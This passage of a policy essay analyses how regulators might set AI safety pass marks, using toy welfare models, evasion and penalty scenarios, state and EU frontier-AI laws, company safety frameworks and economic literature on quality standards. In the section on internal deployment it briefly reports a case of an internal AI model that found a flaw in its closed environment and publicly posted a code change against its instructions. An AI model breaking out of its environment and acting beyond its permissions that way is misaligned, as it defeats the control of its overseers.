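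In Leland's model, buyers themselves suffer from bad quality, which limits how far his result applies to dangerous AI models. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes accidents that harm a firm's customers from those that harm third parties. Customers will pay for a product that is less likely to hurt them, which gives the firm some reason to be careful, but they have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The case for a mandatory mark is therefore stronger for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where most victims are strangers, than for bad advice to a paying user.

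The same distinction weakens the case for publishing full results instead of setting a pass mark. Costrell found that if employers could see how much each student had learned, students at the top and bottom would work harder and those in the middle would do less. The total would usually rise when students differ widely. Published safety scores could likewise reward a low-cost developer for going beyond the mark, but only if its customers, insurers or investors cared about the score.

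### Separate marks

In his 1989 book *Regulation and Markets*, the economist Daniel Spulber explained why a common standard is inefficient. As Trout reports the argument, extra care eventually costs more than the harm it prevents, and firms with different costs reach that point at different levels of care, so one standard is wrong for most of them. Spulber adds that if the firms compete, the standard also changes their production costs and so shifts business between them.

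In the AI example, each extra unit of safety prevents one unit of harm, and the cost of a little more safety is s/k per unit. The right level is therefore s = k, which is 2 for the middle developer and 1 for the high-cost developer. The low-cost developer should reach 3, which would eliminate harm, but it can only afford 2.83. Separate marks of 2.83, 2 and 1 raise total welfare from 1.70 to 2.13.

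About three-quarters of this gain comes from asking more of the low-cost developer. Readmitting the high-cost developer adds only 0.10, and would add nothing if the benefit of a model were 2.5 instead of 2.6. The example is therefore a better argument for demanding more from developers that are good at safety than for being lenient with the others. Leniency also allows a much more harmful model, which the total doesn't show. At a mark of 1, the high-cost developer's model causes harm of 2, compared with 0.17 from the low-cost developer's model, and the people harmed are unlikely to accept the expense of its safety work as a justification.

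Insurance will probably not correct the problem. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, notes that insurers already offer lower premiums to customers who take more care. But to undo the effect of a uniform standard, they would have to overstate the risk of firms that find care cheap and understate the risk of firms that find it expensive, and he sees no reason for them to do that. An insurer pays only for accidents that the firm is liable for, so it gains little from care well above the legal standard. It also cannot openly accept care far below that standard.

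A regulator setting separate marks itself would need to know each developer's safety capability, k, which the developer has reason to misstate. It could instead try to raise k for the developers that struggle. If the high-cost developer's k rose from 1 to 2, all three could meet a uniform mark of 2, and total welfare would be 2.30, more than separate marks achieve. That figure leaves out the cost of helping. There are precedents for this kind of help in other industries. Trout writes that American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. Publishing safety research, or giving small developers access to tested filters, might similarly help AI developers improve safety.

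### When an excluded developer releases anyway

So far we have assumed that an excluded developer keeps its model off the market. Suppose instead that it releases the model outside the regime, with no safeguards and twice the usual harm. Each such model then brings society a benefit of 2.6 but causes harm of 6, a net loss of 3.4.

| Pass mark | Total if excluded developers stop | Total if they release anyway |
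|---|---|---|
| 1.41 for all | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 2 for all | 1.70 | −1.70 |
| 2.83 for all | 1.43 | −5.37 |
| 2.83, 2 and 1 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

The best uniform mark falls from 2 to 1.41, the highest that all three developers can bear. Separate marks now add 0.84 to what the best uniform mark achieves, twice as much as before, because they leave no developer with a reason to evade.

Even a small risk of evasion can change the regulator's choice. Raising the mark from 1.41 to 2 gains 0.41 if the high-cost developer stops, but each release outside the regime loses 3.4. The higher mark is therefore worse if the chance of such a release exceeds 12 per cent.

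This result depends heavily on the assumption that harm doubles. If an evading model did no more harm than any other model without safeguards, society would lose only 0.4 on it. A mark of 2 would then give a total of 1.30, practically the same as the 1.29 at the lower mark. The result also depends on whether the developer abandons safety work altogether. In their work on school standards, Betts and Costrell distinguish between students who fail only because the standard has risen and students whom the higher standard discourages from trying. Similarly, a developer that had already built safeguards to meet a mark of 1.41 might keep them after the mark rose to 2, and its release outside the regime would then do less harm than the example assumes.

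### Who could release outside the regime?

Open-weight release comes closest to the doubled harm of the example, since Anterola and colleagues gave it twice the exposure factor of a public interface. A regulator can punish a developer that publishes a model's weights, but it can't recall the copies. A company that earns its money by selling access to its model would gain little from publishing the weights instead, since anyone could then run the model without paying, so it would probably stop or delay its release. A developer that already publishes its weights and earns its money in other ways would be more tempted to publish.

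Foreign developers may be beyond the regulator's reach. A Chinese company that fails an American evaluation can still release its model at home, and Americans can download the weights. Its incentive to comply depends on how much it would lose in the regulator's own market. A company that hopes to sell to American businesses has a strong reason to comply, while one with hardly any American revenue can ignore the rule.

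If a developer would release dangerous models whatever the mark, the regulator has no reason to lower the mark on its account. Critics of strict rules often argue that foreign developers would do this. Suppose the high-cost developer would release outside the regime at any mark. Society would then lose 3.4 at every mark, and the best mark for the other two developers would still be 2. The case for a lower mark rests on developers that would comply with 1.41 but evade 2. A regulator should therefore identify the developers near that margin and disregard those that would never comply.

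A developer can also keep a model that fails and use it internally. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned deployment, including deployment inside the company, as one of five major challenges for approval regulation. The doubled harm is unrealistic here for misuse by outsiders, because they have no access to the model, but the model itself may do something harmful. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* (2026), a draft discussed further below, recounts a case that OpenAI described in July 2026. One of its internal models spent about an hour finding a flaw in the closed environment where it was working, then posted a proposed code change publicly on the software site GitHub, against its instructions. OpenAI paused internal access. An evaluation required only before public release would have come too late to prevent this. Salvador recommends regulating from early development onwards, with a permit before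 training begins and better legal protection for employees who report violations.

### Penalties and their limits

In the evasion example, releasing outside the regime was worth barely more than not releasing at all. If it were worth much more, developers that could bear the cost of meeting the mark would leave the regime too. Suppose a developer earns the full 1 outside the regime but faces an expected penalty of 0.5, which is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches it. It will comply only if meeting the mark costs it no more than 0.5. The highest marks the three developers will accept fall to 2, 1.41 and 1. The best uniform mark is now 1, and total welfare is only 0.925.

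W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser reached the general form of this result in 1979. *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited* (Jones, 1989) summarises their advice that an agency that cannot enforce full compliance should usually choose a less strict standard than one that can. In the AI example, the advice holds even if evasion does not double the harm, because a mark of 1 then gives 0.925 and a mark of 1.41 gives 0.88.

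Their model assumes a fixed penalty for a violation of any size, and Jones shows that the advice depends on this. A developer that has decided to violate the standard gains nothing from partial safety work under a fixed penalty, but a penalty that grows with the shortfall gives it a reason to do some. Suppose the regulator sets the mark at 1.5 and charges a developer 1 for each unit its model falls short. The low-cost and middle developers meet the mark. The high-cost developer stops at s = 1, because going further would cost more than it saved in charges. It spends 0.5 on safety, pays 0.5 to the regulator and breaks even. Total welfare is 1.46, higher than the 1.29 under a uniform mark when excluded developers evade.

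This turns the mark into something closer to a tax, and the regulator has to let developers pay to release models that fail. That may be reasonable for fraud or ordinary malware, where each additional unit of harm is about as bad as the last, but few governments would accept payment for the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons.

*The Social Cost of Uniform Regulatory Standards* considers a related remedy for health and environmental rules, which is to enforce them imperfectly. Firms with very high costs can then pay the expected penalty instead of doing safety work that isn't worth its cost. The paper warns that enforcement agencies are likely to care more about the benefits of compliance than its costs, and so enforce too much. In the AI example, however, a developer that ignores the mark does more harm than good even when the harm does not double, so overlooking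 its violation would be a mistake.

The regulator could instead raise the expected penalty above 1, so that no developer would gain by evading and the best uniform mark would return to 2. But if the regulator catches only one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than ten times what the release is worth, and a young company may not have that much money. Trout calls this problem judgment-proofness, meaning that a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. He also reports research by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model suggests that firms take too little care when their main danger is running out of money through poor sales. Large fines may therefore fail to deter the struggling developers who are tempted to evade a strict mark.

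### Joining and complying

Developers can sometimes choose whether to join a regime, for instance when it is international or run by an industry body. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* treats joining and complying as separate decisions. The source is weak, since the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the draft under its rule against machine-written work, and the draft's numbers are invented. But the model is simple and its algebra is correct.

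A member receives a value V from belonging to the regime and pays C to follow the rules. A member that cheats avoids C and gains an extra G, but spends H on hiding the cheating. Regulators fine a cheat F with probability p and, by mistake, fine an honest member F with probability q. Staying outside is worth zero. The fine must be greater than (G + C − H)/(p − q) to deter cheating, but less than (V − C)/q for honest developers to join despite the risk of a mistaken fine.

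In the draft's example, V is 0.48, C is 0.20, G is 0.35 and H is 0.10, and the regime fines half of all cheats and 6 per cent of honest members. Any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 then deters cheating and is acceptable to honest developers. A stricter mark raises the cost C, which increases the minimum fine and reduces the maximum. The two limits meet when C is about 0.39, and above that no fine achieves both aims.

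Safety capability determines which developers reach that point. In the three-developer example, a developer with half the safety capability of another pays twice as much to meet the same mark, such as 0.40 instead of 0.20. Only a fine of at least 1.48 would stop the less capable developer from cheating, but it would leave if the fine were above 1.33. A regulator that caught 75 per cent of cheats instead of 50 could keep it from both cheating and leaving with any fine between 0.94 and 1.33, without lowering the mark.

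Losing one member can also drive out others. The draft assumes that membership is worth more when the regime covers a larger share of the world's most advanced AI capacity. In its example, the regime covers 60 per cent, and with a fine of 1.46, honest developers stay only while coverage is above 36 per cent. Nobody has measured these values. A national regulator that can close its market to outsiders faces less risk of losing members. An international regime without that power might have to start with a mark that most large developers can afford to meet, and raise it as safety becomes cheaper.

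## Should more capable models face a stricter mark?

In the three-developer example, every model would have done the same harm without safeguards. Real models differ, so a regulator that wants to treat developers equally has to decide what should be equal. It could require equally effective safeguards, for example that every filter block 95 per cent of harmful requests. It could require that the risk remaining after safeguards be the same, so a more dangerous model would need better safeguards. Or it could set a relative mark, under which a new model passes if it is no more dangerous than models already on the market.

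### Who pays under each kind of mark

Suppose a leader has k = 4 and a model that would do 3.5 units of harm without safeguards. A follower has k = 1 and a weaker model that would do 1.5 units. As before, each unit of safety removes one unit of harm, reaching safety level s costs s²/(2k), and releasing a model earns its developer 1.

| Mark | Leader's safety level | Leader's cost | Leader's residual harm | Follower's safety level | Follower's cost | Follower's residual harm |
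|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same safeguards (s = 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.28 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Same residual risk (at most 1) | 2.5 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 1 |
| No worse than a model on sale that does harm of 3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

If both developers comply, total harm is 2 whether the regulator requires equal safeguards or equal residual risk. But equal safeguards cost the developers 1.41 in total, compared with 0.91 for equal residual risk. Under equal safeguards, the follower would also have to spend more than the 1 it earns, so it would withdraw. The regulator would then have excluded a model that would have done no harm and kept one that does harm of 2. China's 90 per cent rule risks the same outcome.

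Requiring equal residual risk costs less here partly because the leader happens to be good at safety. If the leader had k = 1, it would have to spend 3.13 to reduce its model's harm to 1, and it would leave the market. A developer can afford to meet this limit only if the harm its model would do without safeguards is at most 1 + √(2k), which is 2.41 for k = 1 and 3.83 for k = 4. The limit is therefore hardest to meet for a developer with a strong model and expensive safety, which may be Z.ai's position.

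Whether a more capable model justifies more spending on safety depends on how safeguards work. In the example, a unit of safety removes the same amount of harm from any model, so it's worth no more on a dangerous one. But a real filter blocks a share of harmful requests. Blocking another 10 per cent of those requests would prevent harm of 0.35 from the leader's model and 0.15 from the follower's. If this cost 0.2, it would be worth doing only for the leader's model. Anterola and colleagues also assume that safeguards cut a share of the harm, and on that assumption costs and benefits alone favour a stricter mark for stronger models.

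A stronger model also needs more evidence. Under the $1 billion limit that Anterola and colleagues used, Mythos Preview could have 1.5 per cent of the exposure that unrestricted access allows, and a model twice as dangerous could have only 0.7 per cent. Kaur calculates that showing a failure is half as common takes about twice as many trials without a failure.

### What current laws require

California, New York and Illinois have substantially harmonised laws on frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

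The revenue test determines how much a developer must do. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they apply, and summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk whenever they release a new model.

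None of the three states sets a numerical pass mark in its rules on frameworks and assessments. The numbers in those rules determine which companies the laws cover and which disasters count as catastrophic. Each large developer chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards, and the state can punish it for ignoring them. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, violations include a developer's breach of its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, an amount Anthropic earned in less than half an hour at its August 2026 rate.

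From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and reports whether it has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and disclosure. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore receive a clean report by following it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write further rules, so the state's requirements may eventually become more specific.

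The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a lower computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its Safety and Security chapter, which, according to the European Commission, concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. The chapter requires these providers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk, so it contains no numerical pass mark either.

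The Act's preamble calls for simplified ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply without excessive cost. The Code also relaxes some requirements for models that resemble ones already judged safe. A provider need not publish summaries of its framework and model report if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, a provider can also skip the independent outside evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator.

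This relative mark is fairly safe because it compares the new model with one that has met the Code's requirements. The regulator still has to prevent small allowances from accumulating. If each new model were allowed to be 10 per cent riskier than the last and then serve as the next comparison, the seventh could be almost twice as risky as the original. Requiring the reference model to have had its own full assessment would prevent this.

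### Safety frameworks and competitors

The American laws largely enforce developers' own frameworks, so those frameworks determine how strict the requirements are. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, explains that companies use capability thresholds as a proxy for risk, and commit to adding safeguards when a model reaches one, or to stopping if the safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, has two levels. A model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

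Safeguards therefore become stricter as models become more capable, as a limit on residual risk would require, but few outsiders could tell whether they become strict enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

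Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, a practice that Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a model of High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that reducing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction publicly. It also committed to staying more protective than the rival.

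That last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both had this clause, they could not keep citing each other to justify going lower, because each would have to stay above the other. But both could fall almost to the level of a careless third company. In the example, if that third company stopped at a safety level of 0.5, the leader could drop from 2.5 to just above 0.5.

Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, which recommended some measures for the whole industry. The company said that its own adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do little for society if only one company applies them.

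Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for this condition is that a company that pauses without a lead may let a less careful rival get ahead. But a close race may have no clear leader. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had all adopted this condition in May 2026 and judged their lead by Epoch AI's index, probably none would have had to pause, because their scores were too close to rank.

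### When a rival's risk is a good excuse

A sound argument supports these clauses. Suppose two developers each have a model like the leader's, and attackers always use the less protected one. If one developer stops at a safety level of 0.5, attackers can do harm of 3 whatever the other does. The other developer would spend an extra 0.75 to go from 0.5 to 2.5 without preventing any harm.

If both developers went to 2.5, harm would fall by 2 at an extra cost of 1.5. Neither has a reason to do this alone, but a regulator can require it of both through a mandatory mark. So a clause that makes sense for a company acting alone makes little sense for a regulator with power over all the companies.

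A stricter domestic mark would do little to hinder attackers if a foreign developer beyond the regulator's power has already published the weights of an equally dangerous model. But open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by roughly four to eight months in 2026, so a relative mark could be strict for a new frontier model at first and loosen as open models caught up. Those months could be valuable if defenders used them to fix the weaknesses that the new model can exploit.

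The argument also applies only to harms that attackers could cause equally well with another model. If a model escapes its developer's control, for example, a badly protected rival model does not reduce the damage. A relative mark is therefore easier to defend for misuse than for accidents and loss of control.

The American state laws take existing sources of danger into account, but more narrowly than the companies do. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's chatbot that would provide them. This seems a good way to recognise that some information is harmless to repeat without letting developers use one another as an excuse.

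### Lighter marks for small and new developers

The usual argument for leniency is that strict rules could leave the market to a few large firms. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and charges only large developers for the running costs of its AI office.

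Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, calculate how much a looser safety requirement could help a new entrant. In their simplified market, an incumbent and an entrant each train a statistical model. Every training example has one answer that is best for performance and another that is best for safety. A company labels a share α of its examples with the performance answer and the rest with the safety answer. It chooses α to maximize performance while keeping its safety violation below a limit, τ, beyond which its reputation suffers. The paper assumes that the entrant's limit is looser because the public and regulators watch the incumbent more closely.

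The entrant can enter the market once it has the N training examples it needs to perform at least as well as the incumbent. If the entrant has no safety limit, N is finite even when the incumbent has unlimited data. The safety answers in the incumbent's training set limit its performance, so the entrant can eventually overtake it. N is larger when performance and safety are more closely aligned, because the incumbent then gives up less performance.

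If the incumbent has a limited amount of data, the amount an entrant must collect, N, grows in proportion to the incumbent's amount raised to a power c. For values meant to resemble language models, c falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0 as the incumbent's data set grows. When c is 0.75, a 16-fold increase in the incumbent's data raises N only 8-fold. When c reaches 0, more data gives the incumbent no further protection from competition.

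The entrant's advantage disappears quickly as the two safety limits converge. Against an incumbent with unlimited data, halving the gap between the limits multiplies N by nearly 8 at first, and by about 15 once the gap is smaller. In this model, a uniform mark could make entry much harder, and a slightly lighter mark for newcomers would help them far less than a much lighter one.

But the paper measures barriers to entry and leaves out the harm that the newcomer's model does. The newcomer succeeds because it is less safe. By the time it enters, it performs at least as well as the incumbent, so customers have good reason to choose it, and its weaker safeguards may soon apply to a large share of the market. An exemption for new companies would need to end before that happened. The paper also models damage to a company's reputation, so its exact figures should not be used to set a legal pass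 mark.

A more basic objection is that a model does not become safer because its developer is poor. Suppose a start-up with k = 1 has a model as dangerous as the leader's. If the model's benefit to society is 2.6, as in the earlier example, releasing it without safeguards leaves society worse off by 0.9. Even with the amount of safety work that is best for society, s = 1, the loss is 0.4, so keeping the model off the market is better than making an exception for it.

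A developer's size matters somewhat, because a company with few customers exposes fewer people to its model's mistakes. Total harm from scams and faulty advice probably rises with the number of users. But a group trying to build a biological weapon needs only one account, and it can look for the provider with the weakest safeguards. If the developer publishes its model's weights, the regulator can infer almost nothing from the developer's size about how many people will use them.

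A limit on residual risk is already easy for most small developers to meet. The follower in the example has to spend only 0.13 because its model is less dangerous. It needs no exemption from the safety requirement, but it may need help paying to prove that it complies. Testing a weak model can cost about as much as testing a strong one. If an evaluation cost 0.2, the follower would spend more on the test than on its safeguards.

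Relief for small developers should therefore make it less expensive to prove that a model meets the mark, without changing the permitted risk. The regulator could pay for their evaluations, or begin with a short capability test and require the full evaluation only if the result is worrying. The European exemption for similar models does something like this by letting a provider skip an expensive outside evaluation if it can show that its model closely resembles a compliant one.

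The American revenue test gives smaller developers the wrong kind of relief. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million need not publish a framework or summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk, so regulators may lack the information to tell whether its model is dangerous. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 is already just months behind the leading American models, but if the company's revenue kept doubling every year, it would not pass $500 million until 2028, and Z.ai would not become a large developer until 2029. Californian legislators noted that models from smaller companies may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

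### Tiers for models or tiers for companies

A regulator can define its tiers by properties of the model, such as training computation and measured capability, or by properties of the company. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The final law kept the computing test but followed California in adding company revenue.

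*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for tiers based on the company. It suggests, as an example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up would know it was exempt, and legislators would rarely have to revise the spending threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

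Like Salvador, they doubt that training computation is a good sign of danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was probably trained with well under 10²⁶ operations, but it outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It was one of a new kind of model that gains ability by spending longer on each answer. According to Pistillo, DeepSeek-V3 purportedly beat GPT-4o on several benchmarks with a reported training cost of $5.576 million, so a threshold of $100 million would have missed it.

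Computation is also difficult to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs, or the computation used to generate artificial training data. If a developer used a covered model to discover a more efficient design, then used that design to train a smaller model, lawmakers would have to decide whether the smaller model was covered too. States could answer these questions differently, and companies could arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

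Using measured capability avoids these problems, but it can give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring them under the rules. This objection is strong when developers test their own models. It is weaker when a regulator requires independent tests of every model above some low threshold, because developers then cannot choose not to look.

A company-based system can also cover dangers that no test of a model would reveal. An employee might sabotage a safety system, a foreign government might steal the methods used to train a powerful model, or the developer's models might be dangerous only in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan are right that a regulator has to examine the company's conduct as well, but that doesn't make a company's size a good guide to how well its model should resist misuse.

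A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would fall below the states' revenue threshold but could still exceed a spending threshold. The states also count revenue from any business, so a car maker that trained one model above the computing threshold would immediately be a large frontier developer. Splitting a company into smaller ones would probably not avoid either kind of test, since the state laws already add up the revenues of affiliates and courts have long experience with such schemes.

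Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may fail if dangerous abilities spread to developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. The results for GLM-5.2 suggest that such a spread is no longer a remote possibility. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is mainly about which developers to regulate, and leaves open how strict the requirements should be. A regulator could therefore use spending to choose which companies to supervise closely, and still base each model's pass mark on the harm that model could do. A small company would escape routine supervision, but would have to meet the same limit on residual risk if a short test showed that its model was dangerous.

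Any fixed threshold will also cover more models over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above 10²⁶ operations will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Total harm could grow with that number even if every model passes. If 200 models each added harm of $1 billion a year, the total would be $200 billion, though it would be lower to the extent that criminals switched from one model to another. A regulator that cares about total harm may therefore have to tighten the limit for each model as the number of models grows.

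California may instead narrow its coverage. By January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions so that they apply to models and developers at the frontier. A higher computing threshold would exempt companies that have fallen behind. But once better models exist, it could also exempt a model as dangerous as today's leading models, even if society's defences against it had not improved.

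## Which developers gain from a strict mark?

A developer that can make its models safe cheaply can profit from a strict mark if the mark drives out a rival whose customers then have to buy elsewhere. If every rival stays in the market, the mark mostly costs that developer money too. The same company may therefore have commercial reasons to oppose a mild mark but welcome a strict one.

### Taking over a rival's customers

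In the earlier example, a developer's revenue disappeared when it left the market. Here, customers instead spend 3 in total on AI models regardless of who sells them, and the developers still in the market share that sum equally. When all three developers are in the market, each earns 1, as before. Reaching a mark of s still costs a developer s²/(2k), and a developer leaves when that cost exceeds what it can earn.

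The high-cost developer (k = 1) leaves when the mark passes 1.41. The other two then earn 1.5 each before safety costs, so the middle developer (k = 2) can stay until the mark reaches 2.45 instead of 2. The table gives each developer's profit after safety costs.

| Pass mark | Low-cost developer | Middle developer | High-cost developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.41 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
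| Just above 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.00 | leaves |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | out |
| 2.45 | 0.75 | 0 | out |
| Just above 2.45 | 2.25 | leaves | out |
| 3 | 1.88 | out | out |

At a mark of 1.41, the low-cost developer spends 0.25 on safety and gains no customers, so it would rather have no mark. A slightly higher mark brings it half of the high-cost developer's revenue and leaves it better off than with no mark. The cost of further safety work cancels this gain by the time the mark reaches 2. The low-cost developer does best just above 2.45, where it is the only seller left. The middle developer never does better than it would with no mark, and the high-cost developer always does worse. Only the low-cost developer therefore has a commercial reason to lobby for a strict mark, and only for one between 1.41 and 2 or above 2.45.

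The low-cost developer's gain depends on the departing developer's customers switching to the two developers that stay rather than giving up AI models. A mark just above 1.41 would benefit the low-cost developer only if more than half of the departing developer's lost revenue went to those two.

The rival also has to be worth removing. The three developers in the example are the same size, but real developers vary widely. On the revenue figures given earlier, Anthropic's revenue would grow by less than 0.2 per cent if all of Z.ai's customers moved to it. A large developer therefore gains little from taking a small rival's current customers. It has more to gain from stopping a small rival that might grow, or one whose low prices force everyone else to charge less.

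### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the general strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until a smaller one gives up. The large firm loses more than its victim at first, because it sells more, and it may never earn the money back. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't need to take such losses. The rivals cut their output at once, which lets the firm charge more or sell more even if nobody leaves the market. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm that wants it.

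A dominant firm can gain from raising its rivals' costs even if its own costs also rise. In a case that Salop and Scheffman cite, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs for every firm, but it hurt small, labour-intensive firms more than dominant, capital-intensive ones. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

Suppose a mark requires safeguards that add $10 a month to what rivals pay to serve one more customer. For every $1 the monthly price rises, rivals are willing to serve three more customers, and one customer stops buying. If the dominant firm keeps its sales constant, the price rises by 10 × 3/(3 + 1), or $7.50. The firm gains if the safeguards add less than $7.50 a month to its own average cost per customer. If three customers stopped buying instead of one, the price would rise by only $5, so a strict mark helps the firm most when customers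 have few alternatives.

In this calculation, the mark raises the cost of serving each additional customer. Some AI safeguards, such as a filter that checks every request, do add a cost per customer, but much of the cost of passing an evaluation is the same for a thousand customers as for a million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that most of the economic theory has concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost gives a rival no reason to raise its price or serve fewer people unless it drives the rival out of the market, so the low-cost developer's profit in the example rises only when another developer leaves.

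Salop and Scheffman also show that established firms can all gain from a rule that raises their costs equally, provided that newcomers cannot easily enter. The rule must raise the cost of serving one more customer by more than it raises the average cost, and customers must be reluctant to stop buying. Each firm's price can then rise by more than its average cost. Large AI developers therefore may not dislike a rule that burdens them all equally.

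### When strictness hurts the leader

In another group of economic models, a minimum standard instead reduces the profit of the firm with the best product. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, considered firms that choose how good to make their products and then compete on price. Buyers prefer better products, but some will pay more for quality than others. Firms can then avoid a price war if one sells a good product at a high price and another sells a basic product at a low one.

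A minimum standard forces the seller of the basic product to improve it, which brings the two products closer in quality. The seller of the better product improves it too, to restore some of the difference. But each further improvement costs more, so the gap still narrows and the firms compete harder on price. All consumers are better off in Ronnen's model, including those who would have bought a product above the standard anyway.

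Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, gives the profit equations for two firms in a market of this kind. Solving them for firms with equal costs gives the following profits, scaled so that each firm's own profit without a standard is 100.

| Minimum standard, relative to the basic product's quality without one | Seller of the better product | Seller of the basic product |
|---|---|---|
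| No standard | 100 | 100 |
| 10% higher | 97 | 99 |
| 25% higher | 92 | 94 |
| 50% higher | 83 | 75 |
| Just under double | 65 | 0 |
| Just over double | 128 | leaves |

The seller of the better product already meets all of these standards, but it loses a third of its profit before its rival leaves the market. It then becomes a monopolist and earns more than it did without a standard. It also lowers its product's quality by about 5 per cent because it no longer has to compete.

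In *Duopoly and quality standards*, Crampes and Hollander (1995) assumed instead that better quality makes each unit more expensive to produce. They also found that a mild standard reduces the high-quality firm's profit, and that it helps the low-quality firm. The low-quality firm benefits because its rival moves further upmarket, while the very small improvement it is forced to make costs it almost nothing. With the fixed costs in Lutz's equations, however, this benefit is never more than about a thousandth of one per cent of the low-quality firm's profit. It turns into a loss once the standard is about 0.7 per cent above the quality the firm would have chosen, so a developer with weak safeguards should not count on benefiting.

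In Lutz's paper, a foreign firm sells the better product, perhaps because it entered the market first, although quality costs it 1.5 times as much as it costs the domestic firm. The government sets a standard at about twice the domestic firm's current quality and half the foreign firm's. The foreign firm passes easily, but the domestic firm can no longer make a profit from a basic product, so it raises its quality above the foreign firm's. The foreign firm then cannot make a profit at any permitted level of quality, while the domestic firm's profit rises 23-fold. Lutz reports that consumers gain too, but his formula shows a slight loss, with their benefit falling from 0.0159 to 0.0156 in the paper's units.

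A firm can thus lose its market because of an evaluation that it passes comfortably. A strict standard can also favour a less efficient firm. *Minimum Quality Standards and Equilibrium Selection with Asymmetric Firms* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2005) studies a market in which either firm could end up as the high-quality seller. It shows that a high enough standard can make the less efficient domestic firm the more likely high-quality seller, at the expense of a more efficient foreign rival.

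In these models, as in the three-developer example, a low-cost leader loses from a mark that everyone can meet and may gain from one that drives a rival out. In the example, the leader loses only because it pays for more safety work, while in Ronnen's model it also loses some of its power to charge more than its rival.

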